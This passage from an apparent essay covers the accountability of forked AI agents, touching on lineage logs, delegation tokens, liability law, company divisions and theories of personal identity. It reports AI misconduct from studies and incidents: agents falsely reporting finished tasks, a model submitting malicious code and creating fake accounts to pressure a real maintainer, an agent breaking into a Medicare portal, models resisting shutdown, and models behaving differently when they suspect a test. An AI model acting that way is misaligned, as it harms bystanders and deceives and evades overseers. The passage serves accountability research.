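The first item includes both the time of the fork and the time of the checkpoint because they can differ. If somebody forks the agent at noon from a 9 am checkpoint, the new copy's memory won't include an order placed at 10 am. Each action also needs two times, when it was requested and when it was received. An order that the original requested at 11:59 may reach the supplier at 12:01, and a record with only the second time would make it look like A's order.

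If the clinic forked its agent on a Wednesday, part of its record might look like this:

| Entry | Time | Agent | Event | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 411 | Tuesday, 3:10 pm | Original | Orders 40 boxes of gloves for $400, though the stock request was for 4 | Standing permission for routine orders |
| 412 | Wednesday, 11:40 am | Original | Reads the stock list, the last event that A and B share | Standing permission to check stock |
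| 413 | Wednesday, noon | None | Office manager forks the agent; A keeps the old identifier | Office manager's login |
| A1 | Wednesday, 12:01 pm | A | Gets a new key and the job of answering S | Forking program |
| B1 | Wednesday, 12:01 pm | B | Gets a new identifier, a new key and a limit of $500 an order | Forking program |
| A2 | Thursday, 10:15 am | A | Orders $2,900 of syringes | Approval 17 |
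| B2 | Monday, 9:30 am | B | Orders $500 of dressings, the first of three such orders | B's token for that day |

The glove order is entry 411, so it belongs to neither copy, although both remember it.

The program around the model should write these entries. In Shapira, Wendler and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. The agents could edit every file in their workspace, including their memory logs and their own instructions. Several agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not.

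The record should also include who asked for the action. In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent told it a secret and then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it reset its email setup and lost access to its own mail. An entry that read only "agent resets email" would omit that she had asked for the deletion and approved the reset.

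### Identifiers, tokens and logs

Arbel and colleagues open their article with an invented case from 2030. A man lets an AI app improve his internet connection, and the app starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defense contractor's network. One agent involved called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", but nobody claims it, and several others no longer exist. A name is little use to an investigator unless someone issued it and recorded whom it belonged to.

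*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as one chat session, with information attached for anyone who deals with that instance. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent identifiers to the process numbers that let an operating system restrict one program without stopping the rest. Businesses could refuse to deal with an agent that has no identifier. The paper also acknowledges that attackers could use identifiers to pick out particular agents and their users.

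An identifier for each instance is the right level of detail for a fork, provided that B gets its own before it acts. The information attached to B's identifier should also include its parent and the time of the split. Otherwise a supplier that has barred the old agent would treat B as a newcomer.

Many services already use an alternative, access tokens. The actor claim described earlier names the agent now acting and may list earlier ones, but services treat the earlier names as information only. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, a March 2026 draft by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, proposes a fuller history. For each handover of authority, the token would contain the two agents' identifiers, the time and optionally the permissions passed on. The authorization server must sign each entry, and the agent that gave the authority should sign it too, so that a dishonest server couldn't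 invent a handover alone.

Their sample token includes the words a user saw before pressing "confirm" and a note on how the agent interpreted them. In the example, the user agreed to let an assistant "manage cart", and the agent took this to include checking stock. A note like that would help the clinic work out whether a wrong order came from the office manager's instruction or the agent's interpretation of it.

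Sweeney has the delegation server sign a receipt naming both agents and both tokens for each handover. The server must keep records of what the user consented to for at least 90 days, which may be too short for a clinic that discovers an overpayment four months later. Sweeney also warns that the model an agent runs on is only self-reported. The credential will still work if an operator replaces the model.

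Both designs record how authority passed from one agent to another, but that record can miss a fork. If the forking program gives A and B separate tokens from one root, as recommended earlier, neither token's history includes the other copy. The tokens also wouldn't show that A and B both remember the rival's quote.

A tamper-evident log can fill this gap. Each entry includes a hash of everything before it:

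hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

The code hₙ summarizes the log through entry n. If someone later changes the glove order from 40 boxes to 4, h₄₁₁ and every code after it change. After the fork, the first entries from A and B both build on h₄₁₃, which proves that A and B share a history up to that point and no further.

The clinic could still rewrite the whole log and recompute all the codes. To prevent this, someone outside the clinic has to keep a copy of a recent code. For example, the clinic might email the latest one to its accountant every evening. Sweeney's design includes a tamper-evident log but gives few details of how it works. Sweeney cites another draft in which the user signs an instruction and places it in such a log before the agent acts.

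| Record | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which instance a supplier dealt with | Acts before the fork, if a copy keeps the identifier |
| Actor claim | Which agent presented the token | Earlier handovers, which a service needn't check |
| Signed delegation chain | Who passed authority to whom | Shared memories, and forks that involved no handover |
| Tamper-evident log | The order of events, and whether anyone changed them | Events that nobody logged, and entries that were false from the start |

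The clinic needs the log for its history, and identifiers and tokens so that suppliers' records can be matched to it.

### Re-running the agent to learn why it acted

A complete record shows that the original ordered 40 boxes, but it may not show why. To look for the reason, an investigator can start a copy of the agent from just before the order, change one thing and see whether the copy orders the boxes again. If a person had placed the order, the investigator could only ask them why.

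The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did this after an incident in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, to accept the code. In its reasoning, the model had described the people it was targeting as simulated.

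Mythos 5 may have attacked because it wrongly concluded that nobody real would be hurt. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took a summary of the model's work up to the point where it was about to submit the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the exercise, then had the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person.

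After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Better information about the maintainer would therefore probably not have prevented the original attack, at least at that stage of the task.

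The gap between an agent's answers and its behavior matters in any investigation that relies on questioning. If the office manager asks copy A why "it" ordered 40 boxes, A will read the same records as everyone else and give a plausible reason. Copy B could do the same, so neither answer shows which copy placed the order.

Replays can also help show who was at fault. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and two other models in none. When models differ this much on the same tasks, part of the cause is the model, which its maker controls. If every model had failed about as often, the instructions and the set-up would be the more likely cause.

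The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in these comparisons. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may behave differently when they're real. Several newer models often suspected that their conduct was being tested, and may have behaved better as a result. Much of the evidence about motives comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused the act.

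A handful of replays can easily mislead. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 original runs, or 21%. If a fault appears in 21% of runs, the chance that five replays all go well is

(34/43)⁵ ≈ 0.31.

So an investigator who replayed the agent five times would have almost a one in three chance of seeing nothing wrong.

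To investigate the glove order, the clinic could restore the state before entry 411, connect it to a simulated ordering system and run it 40 times. If the agent orders 40 boxes in 15 of those runs, but in none of another 40 runs where the stock request spells out "four", the wording of the request probably contributed. The test requires the saved context and the same version of the model, which its maker may have withdrawn by then. It also can't distinguish A from B, since both come from the state being tested.

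### Why the law looks past the copy

Under the rules in force in early December 2026, neither A nor B can owe anyone money. A program isn't a legal person, so it can't own property or be sued, and a court has to look for someone who can. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about refunds, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay.

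Agency law is the obvious source of rules about copies, because it already covers agents who appoint others. It defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do part of the principal's work. The agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does, and the subagent's authorised acts bind the principal. If A and B were employees of a purchasing firm, the clinic could hold the firm responsible for both.

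But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats agency as a relationship between persons, and a computer program as something a person uses. A therefore can't be legally responsible for B, and the clinic is responsible for both. If an outside firm runs the agents, the firm can be the clinic's agent in the legal sense, and it can decide for itself how many copies to use.

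Contract law reaches the same result more directly. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every American state has adopted, provides that programs can form a contract between the parties that use them, even if no human reviewed the deal. It calls such programs "electronic agents", but this doesn't make them agents in the older sense. The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which has force only in countries that enact it, attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

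Product liability falls on the manufacturer, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the rules from 1985 continue to apply to older ones. Forking an agent that the clinic already runs probably doesn't count as putting a new product into service, though no court has decided this.

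Two features of the directive make lineage records valuable. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, provided that the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. But only individuals can claim, so the clinic couldn't use the directive to recover the price of its gloves. Individuals can claim only for injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work.

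Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue in defense that the AI did so autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the fault. AB 316 creates no new liability, so the claimant still needs a ground for suing, such as negligence.

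### Three acts at the clinic

The clinic owes the supplier $400 for the gloves ordered before the fork. The fork doesn't change this, because the clinic was the buyer on Tuesday and still is. The clinic may be able to escape the contract if the supplier knew, or should have known, that 40 boxes was a mistake, perhaps because the clinic had ordered 4 every month for years. The UN model law has a similar exception for automated actions that one party couldn't reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known this. Whether the clinic can recover anything from the company that sold it the agent depends mainly on their contract.

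Suppose that after the fork, B buys dressings at twice the usual price. The clinic has to pay, because B was acting for it and within its limits. If the dressings instead contain latex, which the request ruled out, and a patient has an allergic reaction, the patient could sue the clinic for failing to check. In the EU, the patient could also claim against the maker of the agent's software, if a defect in the software caused the wrong order and the software is new enough for the directive to apply. Neither claim depends on whether B counts as the same agent that existed before the fork.

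Which copy acted would matter if different people ran the two. If the clinic ran A itself and hired a contractor to run B, the record would help decide whether the contractor should bear part of the loss. Entry B1 would show what limits B started with and who set them.

Suppose both copies are also allowed to buy alcohol hand gel, and the clinic's storeroom can safely hold 100 litres. On the same morning, A and B each order 60 litres. A fire starts, spreads faster because of the extra gel, and damages the flat next door. An investigator who examined A's conduct and then B's might find no fault in either, because each order would have been safe alone.

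The neighbour doesn't have to choose between the copies, because both orders were the clinic's. A negligence claim would depend on whether the clinic took reasonable care when it ran two buyers with no shared limit on stock. Here, the legal practice of ignoring copies works better than judging each copy separately. If a contractor ran B, a court would have to decide how far each business was responsible, and would want to know whether either copy could have seen the other's order. The lineage record should therefore include the stock figure that each copy saw when it ordered.

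The copies' actions can also combine to cause purely financial harm. If two copies each order $4,000 of supplies from different suppliers when the clinic has $6,000 left in its budget, the clinic owes both suppliers in full, because they had no way to know about the budget.

| Act | Who answers to outsiders | What the lineage record is for |
|---|---|---|
| Glove order | The clinic | Showing that the error came before the split, so a limit on A alone makes no sense |
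| B's order | The clinic; perhaps the software maker if a patient is hurt | Showing who set up B and with what limits |
| Two orders of gel | The clinic, for both together | Showing what each copy could see, and when |

### How responsibility was assigned after the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the breach using documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. On 19 June it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

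Even a complete log may be of little use to the victim if nobody searches it for months. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, and staff there noticed the email the next day.

The Australian government held OpenAI responsible, and nobody in the reports tried to blame a single run of the model. In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calls the incident "completely unacceptable" and says he told OpenAI's chief executive so. The government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for breaking safety rules or for failing to report cyber incidents quickly. An official review also suggested a new crime of failure to prevent harm, which would apply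 to a company that doesn't take reasonable steps to stop a model it developed from behaving harmfully.

Public blame doesn't establish legal liability. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, Albanese didn't answer directly. The case was also unusually simple in one respect, because OpenAI had made the model, run the agent and given it the task, so nobody had to divide responsibility between a maker, a deployer and a user. At the clinic, at least two organisations fill those roles.

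### Acts that nobody could foresee

The main objection to these rules is that a principal can't foresee everything its copies will do. Arbel and colleagues point out that agents make many decisions that no human reviews, which is the purpose of delegating work to them. The man in their story, for example, tapped "Yes" once and went to the kitchen. Forking makes the problem worse because each copy reads different documents, and the possible combinations of their actions multiply quickly.

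The objection is weak for contracts. The clinic gave B the power to order dressings and benefits when B finds a bargain. If the clinic could disown the bad orders, suppliers would bear a risk they can neither see nor control. Even if it can't predict individual orders, the clinic can limit that risk by capping spending, setting a shared stock limit and not letting B fork again. Employers are similarly liable for much of what their staff do at work, including things they would have forbidden.

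Foreseeability already counts in deciding liability for harm to strangers, and AB 316 doesn't change that. But the clinic only has to foresee the harm in fairly general terms. It could know that two buyers who can't see each other's orders may buy too much, even if it never imagined 120 litres of hand gel. The man with the slow internet has a much better defence, since he couldn't have known that his app would start seventeen copies or limited what they did. The company that designed the app could have foreseen the copies and limited them, which is a reason to hold it liable.

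Arbel and colleagues argue that penalties for human owners won't reliably change the behavior of agents the owners can't control. They propose making AI-run companies liable in their own right. At the clinic, a person can lower B's limit or shut B down in a minute, so the owner's liability is enough.

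## How company law divides debts when a company splits

Company law already has rules for something close to a fork. A company can split into two or more companies, each with part of the original's property, and the original's creditors still want to be paid.

### The European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2017/1132* (2017) covers divisions of public limited companies within one member state. In the basic form, a company transfers everything it owns and owes to at least two others, its shareholders get shares in those companies, and it ceases to exist. Its managers must first write a plan that lists precisely which company gets which assets and debts. The companies must publish the plan at least a month before their shareholders vote on it. If the assets or debts change materially before the vote, the managers must report the change.

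The directive has default rules for assets and debts that the plan omits. Suppose a company splits into X, which gets net assets of €6 million, and Y, which gets €2 million, and the plan omits a machine worth €40,000. X and Y share its value in the same ratio, so X gets €30,000 and Y gets €10,000. If the plan instead omits a €40,000 debt, X and Y are jointly and severally liable, so the creditor can demand the full amount from either but can collect it only once.

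Even when the plan assigns a debt to one company, say Y, the creditor can claim from the other, X, if Y doesn't pay. A member state may cap X's liability at the net assets X received. It may also remove that liability if a court supervises the division and a majority of the creditors, holding three-quarters of the debt, agree. Creditors whose claims predate the plan but aren't yet due can ask for safeguards if they can credibly show that the division puts payment at risk.

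The same rules apply where national law lets the original company survive alongside the new ones, as copy A survives a fork. If a court later declares a division void, the obligations the new companies took on in the meantime still stand, and the original company is also liable for them. These rules do not require anyone to decide which successor is really the old company.

### The Johnson & Johnson talc case

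Several American states, including Texas and Delaware, let a company split through a "divisional merger". Texas law allows the plan to give a debt to one new company alone, without the backup liability that European law imposes. In a "Texas two-step", a company divides this way, puts its unwanted debts into one of the new companies, and has that company file for bankruptcy.

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) tried this with lawsuits over its talc products, such as Johnson's Baby Powder. More than 90,000 claimants allege that these gave women cancer. J&J denies that the talc products ever contained asbestos and says nobody has proved that they caused the claimants' cancers.

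The *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas describes how the J&J subsidiary responsible for the talc claims divided in two in 2021. One new company got most of the assets and carried on the business. The other, LTL, got the talc liabilities and had no real business of its own. J&J and the first company promised to fund LTL's talc costs, up to about $60 billion. LTL then filed for Chapter 11, a form of bankruptcy that pauses lawsuits while a company negotiates a plan to settle its debts.

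The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered LTL's bankruptcy case dismissed in *In re LTL Management LLC* (2023). It held that only a company in financial distress may use Chapter 11, and that LTL wasn't in distress because J&J had promised to fund it. The court left open whether bankruptcy law forbids splitting a company to get rid of a product's liabilities. LTL filed again the day its first case ended, this time with funding promised by a J&J subsidiary instead of J&J itself, but that case was dismissed too.

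In 2024 J&J's subsidiary divided into three. Red River got the ovarian and other gynecological cancer claims, Pecos River got the remaining talc claims, and the third company got everything else. Red River filed for bankruptcy with an offer of about $9 billion. The Texas court dismissed the case in March 2025, partly because law firms had cast tens of thousands of votes without their clients' authority, and because the plan would have released other companies from claims without the claimants' consent. J&J went back to fighting the claims in the ordinary courts, and in July 2026 it offered up to $5.5 billion to settle tens of thousands of ovarian cancer lawsuits, according to ABC13 Houston's *Johnson & Johnson offers up to $5.5 billion* (2026).

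None of these rulings decided whether the division itself was lawful. Creditors can challenge a division directly as a fraudulent transfer. According to slides from the American Bankruptcy Institute, ABI (2022), they can show either that the company intended to hinder, delay or defraud them, or that it gave up property for too little in return and was insolvent or became so as a result. Talc claimants brought such a suit in 2024. Mealey's' *J&J Entities Say No Injury In Talc Asset Transfer Case* (2025) reports J&J's reply that the plaintiffs had defeated the bankruptcies by arguing that there was enough money, so they couldn't now complain that the money was out of reach. The argument has some force, because the funding that kept LTL out of bankruptcy also makes it harder to show that the split cheated anyone.

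Creditors can also rely on successor liability. In American law, a company that acquires another's assets usually doesn't take on its debts. The main exceptions are when the acquiring company agreed to take them on, the transfer was fraudulent, or the acquiring company is in substance a continuation of the same business. In 2023 a New Jersey judge let a man pursue his claim that the talc liabilities had passed to J&J's new companies along with the assets and operations (Law360, *J&J Entities Must Face Asbestos-Talc Liabilities, New Jersey Judge Says*, 2023). Shared management can support such a claim. A complaint summarised by the Rhode Island Superior Court (2025) alleges that the old company and its asset-holding successor had the same president during the split.

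Under the European backup rule, a creditor can seek payment from the other company simply because the first one hasn't paid. An American creditor may have to prove fraud or continuity first, which can take years. Some of the women with claims against Red River died while its case was in court. The European rule is the better model for forks because it doesn't require asking why someone made the split. It is less clear how it would treat people who used a product but haven't yet fallen ill, since its safeguards are for claims that predate the plan.

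### Companies run by AIs

These rules work because each company has its own property and its own entry in a public register. Copies A and B have neither. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want to give AI agents both.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI's act to a human, from "thick" identity, which separates AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. They illustrate the difficulty of thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna may confess to Betty's misdeeds, or give Betty her property so that no court can seize it. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

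Whether two copies of an AI count as one agent or two would therefore depend on their goals, which are hard to observe. A copy's goal might be for any copy to help the user, or to do so itself. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models resisted shutdown more when researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. This suggests that the survival of other copies affects how some models behave, but it doesn't provide a way to count agents.

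Their solution, which avoids the counting, is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public register would list its owners and its public keys. One AI would start with the A-corp's private key and could give other AIs tokens with narrower powers, similar to those described earlier for copy B. Each act would carry a digital certificate that identifies the A-corp, and the other party would check it against the register.

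The A-corp has legally acted if, and only if, there is a valid certificate. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp couldn't argue this about a copy, because the law wouldn't recognise the copy as a separate agent.

Suppose the clinic's purchasing agents ran an A-corp with $6,000. If A orders $2,900 of syringes and B orders $1,500 of dressings, the A-corp owes $4,400. It would owe the same if one agent had placed both orders, or if seventeen agents had shared the orders and then shut down. The promise to answer supplier S binds the A-corp both before and after noon, so S doesn't need to know about the fork.

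The number of copies can still affect how much debt the A-corp takes on, so it would need a shared balance, as the clinic does.

### Testing the proposal

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to become coherent agents without anyone designing them that way. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve anything, so the one with the main key has a reason to share broad powers only with AIs that have the same goals. They imagine one copy of Claude that has to book a flight to Istanbul and another that has to book a flight to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key, it might let the second research airport taxis and give it more power as trust grows. An A-corp that trusts the wrong AI will waste its money and eventually be unable to pay for its computing power, so the A-corps that survive should be those whose members work towards the same goals.

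This is plausible as a long-run tendency, and ordinary firms offer some support for it. But the market removes A-corps that lose money, which aren't necessarily the ones that harm other people. An owner can also keep a badly run A-corp alive by adding funds. Shared goals don't prevent carelessness either. In the hospital software experiments described earlier, agents working for the same team often ignored problems outside their own part. A and B could have identical goals and still buy too much hand gel between them.

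The certificate also works much better for contracts than for accidents or break-ins. A supplier can refuse an order that comes without a valid certificate, but the victim of a network break-in has no chance to ask for one. Arbel and colleagues recognise that strangers harmed by an AI can't choose whom they deal with. They would eventually make registration compulsory for AIs that act in public, require businesses to check certificates, and punish those who present false ones. These measures would make it harder for an unregistered agent to buy computing power or spend money, but investigators would still have to trace a break-in through other records.

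An A-corp could also split. Copying an AI wouldn't split the A-corp, because the new copy gets no money unless the A-corp provides some. But the AIs or their owner might register a second A-corp, move the assets there and leave the debts behind. Arbel and colleagues address the multiplication of A-corps in a footnote, arguing that registering and funding each one costs money and that running a business through thousands of entities is inconvenient. That may discourage creating an A-corp for every copy, but the talc case shows that a company will go to considerable trouble over one split if enough money is at stake. Fraudulent-transfer law would still apply. A rule like the European one, under which each successor backs the other's old debts, would remove most of the reason to leave debts behind.

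The most serious weakness is that an A-corp may have very little money. Arbel and colleagues favor limited liability, so the owners would normally lose only what they invested. If A and B each ordered $4,000 of supplies for an A-corp with $6,000, the suppliers might be $2,000 short, whereas the clinic would owe them the full amount. An A-corp with almost no money also has little to lose from a fine, which weakens the deterrent that thick identity was meant to provide. The owners could drain the A-corp themselves by paying out its assets as dividends.

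Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital, when owners mix its money with their own, or when the company is a cover for fraud. Owners would also be liable for harm they ordered or negligently caused. Suppliers could refuse to deal with a poorly funded A-corp, and if these protections proved too weak, legislators could remove limited liability altogether. These replies are reasonable for suppliers, but a neighbour whose flat burns down can't check an A-corp's finances in advance. The proposal sets no minimum for capital or insurance, and it should, at least for A-corps whose work can injure strangers.

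Another objection is that a dangerous AI might behave well until it owned enough property to do serious damage. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that courts can seize property they can see. They add that an AI that can prosper lawfully has less to gain by going rogue. Their reply is least convincing for an AI powerful enough to ignore a court, which is the case people worry about most.

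For now, the clinic does not need an A-corp. It is already a legal entity that can owe S money, and S is better off with a claim on all the clinic's assets than on only $6,000.

### A division plan for copies A and B

The clinic can still borrow the idea of a division plan. Before forking the agent, the program would list what the agent holds and owes, assign each item, and set a default for anything it missed.

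| | Company division in the EU | The clinic's fork |
|---|---|---|
| Listed asset | Goes to the company that the plan names | $4,000 for A and $2,000 for B |
| Forgotten asset | Shared in proportion to net assets | A $360 refund for 36 boxes of gloves adds $240 to A's share and $120 to B's |
| Listed debt | One company owes it, and the others are backups | A answers S; the office manager is the backup |
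| Forgotten debt | Every successor is liable | Both copies are responsible until one of them deals with it |
| Change before the split | Managers report it | The program updates the plan if the agent places an order at 11:59 |
| Reversal of the split | Obligations made in the meantime stand | B's orders stand after a merge |

The default for forgotten debts is the most useful part. Suppose the old agent promised a small supplier a reference and nobody listed the promise. If only copy A inherited unlisted duties, copy B could ignore an email asking about the reference. Under the European default, whichever copy gets the email has to check the shared record and either write the reference or make sure the other copy does.

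Unlike a debt, the duty to keep the rival's quote secret should be listed under both copies in the plan. The clinic also doesn't need to publish the plan a month ahead. Companies have to warn creditors because a split can leave the creditors with a poorer debtor, but the clinic owes S the same answer and the same money before and after noon.

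## What theories of personal identity say about promises and blame

When a company splits, European company law gets its creditors paid without deciding which successor, if either, is the old company. Many philosophers think this couldn't work for people, because a person can owe or deserve something for an act only if they did it. If they are right, then when a person divides, who must keep the original person's promises and who is to blame for their crimes depends on which of the resulting people, if any, is the original.

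In the surgical case, Lefty and Righty each wake up with half of one patient's brain. Suppose that before the operation the patient borrowed $1,000 from a friend and promised to repay it. She also stole a car, a crime that carries a two-year prison sentence, and an airline gave her a voucher for one free flight. Philosophers disagree about what she has become. *Fission theories of Original Guilt* (Effingham 2022) cites a 2020 survey in which 44% of philosophers accepted that personal identity consists in psychological continuity and 40% accepted some rival view.

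### If identity can't branch

On the psychological account, as Khoury and Matheson define it in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, an earlier person is identical with a later one if and only if the later one is *uniquely* psychologically continuous with the earlier one. The uniqueness requirement excludes cases like Lefty and Righty, since one person can't be identical with two. Sydney Shoemaker held a view of this kind. In Robert Nozick's version, the earlier person is identical with whoever continues them most closely, provided that the match is close enough and nobody else ties for closest.

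Lefty and Righty tie, so on both views the patient ceased to exist during the operation, and neither successor borrowed the money or stole the car. If only the borrower can owe the $1,000, nobody owes it now. By the same reasoning, a thief could escape prison by having the same operation.

The result also depends on events that seem to have nothing to do with Lefty. If Righty had died during the operation, Lefty would be the patient, with $1,000 to repay and two years to serve. David Wiggins rules this out with the principle that whether a is identical with b can depend only on a and b. Merricks (1997), in *Fission and Personal Identity over Time*, replies that the principle holds for names but not for descriptions. Who counts as "the tallest woman in town" depends on whether a taller woman has left town, and who counts as "the person with the left half of the brain" might depend on Righty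 in a similar way. The reply may be logically sound, but it is still odd that the friend's claim on Lefty should depend on whether Righty survived.

On Nozick's view, if Lefty kept slightly more of the patient's memories than Righty, Lefty would be the patient and would owe all the money. Righty would owe nothing, despite remembering the loan almost as well.

Merricks also defends the possibility that the patient survives as exactly one of the two, even though nobody could point to a difference between them. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, finds it implausible that she could survive as only one, or as neither. He argues that she would have survived if either half had been transplanted alone, so a double success could hardly be a failure. Merricks answers that this argument is invalid. A weather presenter might sing whenever he is in the shower and calmly read the forecast whenever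 he is on television, but it doesn't follow that he would do both if somebody televised his shower. Similarly, what would happen after either transplant alone doesn't settle what happens after both.

If Merricks is right, one successor may owe the whole debt. But Parfit points out that each would believe she was the survivor, and neither could trust that belief, knowing the other held it too. The friend would have no way to find out which one to ask for the money.

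### Two people all along

On David Lewis's view, two people borrowed the money. He held that a person is a series of momentary stages, each linked to all the others by whatever relation matters in survival. Briggs and Nolan explain in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* that a division involves two such series that share their earlier stages. So the two people had one body and one set of thoughts until the surgeons separated them.

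Both of them therefore promised to repay the loan, and both stole the car. Effingham notes that if one of several people sharing a body steals from a charity box, they all do. Lewis's theory doesn't determine whether the two owe $1,000 together or $1,000 each. A natural reading is that they owe it together, like co-signers who are jointly and severally liable for a single loan.

Awkwardly, this makes the number of borrowers depend on the future. If the surgeons cancel the operation, only one person ever took out the loan. Lewis tried to soften this by counting people as one while they share a stage, so the friend could say before the operation that there was one borrower. Parfit's reply quotes Lewis's admission that this one person "is really two non-identical persons".

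Counting two people before a division also causes trouble for duties. Briggs and Nolan mention whether successors should answer for the original's acts and what division does to personal debts, but they concentrate on what we owe to people in general. In their example, six people share a cherry pie cut into six slices. The first slice gives its eater 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice adds half as much as the one before, so a whole pie gives 63. One of the six then announces that doctors will divide her into 100 people next week. On Lewis's view, all 100 are already at the table. If the other five give her their slices, they lose 160 units between them, while 100 people gain 31 each, or 3,100 in all. Anyone who wants to maximise people's total wellbeing has to give her the whole pie.

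Lewis's way of counting would bring the number of people at the table back to six. Briggs and Nolan doubt that this helps, because someone trying to make the world better has to count benefits across all times, and that means counting 105 people. They find it more promising to add up the wellbeing of stages instead of persons, so that a slice eaten in a shared stage counts once.

### If identity isn't what matters

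Parfit thinks that once we know both successors are fully continuous with the patient, we know everything. Asking which of them she has become is like asking whether the French Socialist Party survived its split in 1881 as one of the two new parties. He thinks the best description is that she is neither, but that this matters little. People who regard division as death, he says, "confuse two with zero", because the relation that makes survival worth having is psychological continuity and connectedness, and she has it to both. Connectedness means the direct links that make up chains of continuity, such as those between an experience and the memory of it, or an intention and the act that carries it out.

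Intentions carry over along with memories. Someone about to divide could intend for one successor to travel the world and the other to stay at home, and each would do as intended unless she changed her mind. The patient could therefore decide before the operation that Lefty will repay the friend. She would have about as much control over this as people usually have over their own future conduct.

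Parfit is more cautious about what the successors deserve. He considers it defensible that desert requires a deep fact of identity beyond continuity. He thinks there is no such fact, so on this view nobody deserves punishment for any past crime. He considers it equally defensible that continuity is enough, in which case Lefty and Righty both deserve punishment for the car. He reaches similar conclusions about promises.

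He does think that weaker connections reduce both desert and the force of a commitment. His example is a Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses at 90 that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at 20, and who may no longer deserve punishment. This doesn't reduce what Lefty or Righty deserves or owes on the day they wake up, when their connections to the patient are as strong as they will ever be.

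Promises may pass to successors more easily than guilt does. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, suggests that it may make sense to think we inherit our parents' commitments, but perhaps not that we deserve punishment for all their crimes. He also notes that a borrower can promise to repay "you and all your later selves", but that "I and all my later selves will repay you" is open to the objection that people can bind only themselves.

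The same essay describes a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. In middle age, he asks her to consent. She may feel that she made the promise to a young man who no longer exists, and that the middle-aged man can't release her from it. A similar problem would arise if the friend who lent the $1,000 divided and one successor forgave the loan while the other demanded payment.

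### Following the body

Other philosophers hold that a person stays with her body. On the biological version of this view that Khoury and Matheson describe, a person is an organism and could survive losing her cerebrum just as she could survive losing a kidney. If the surgeons destroy the rest of the patient's body, she dies, and neither Lefty nor Righty made the promise. If they keep the body alive, the patient is the unconscious organism left behind, which owes $1,000 but cannot pay it. Memory makes no difference on this view. Effingham imagines a criminal who pays a surgeon to erase her memories and then develops a new personality. He thinks that if she is still the same person, we should by default hold her responsible.

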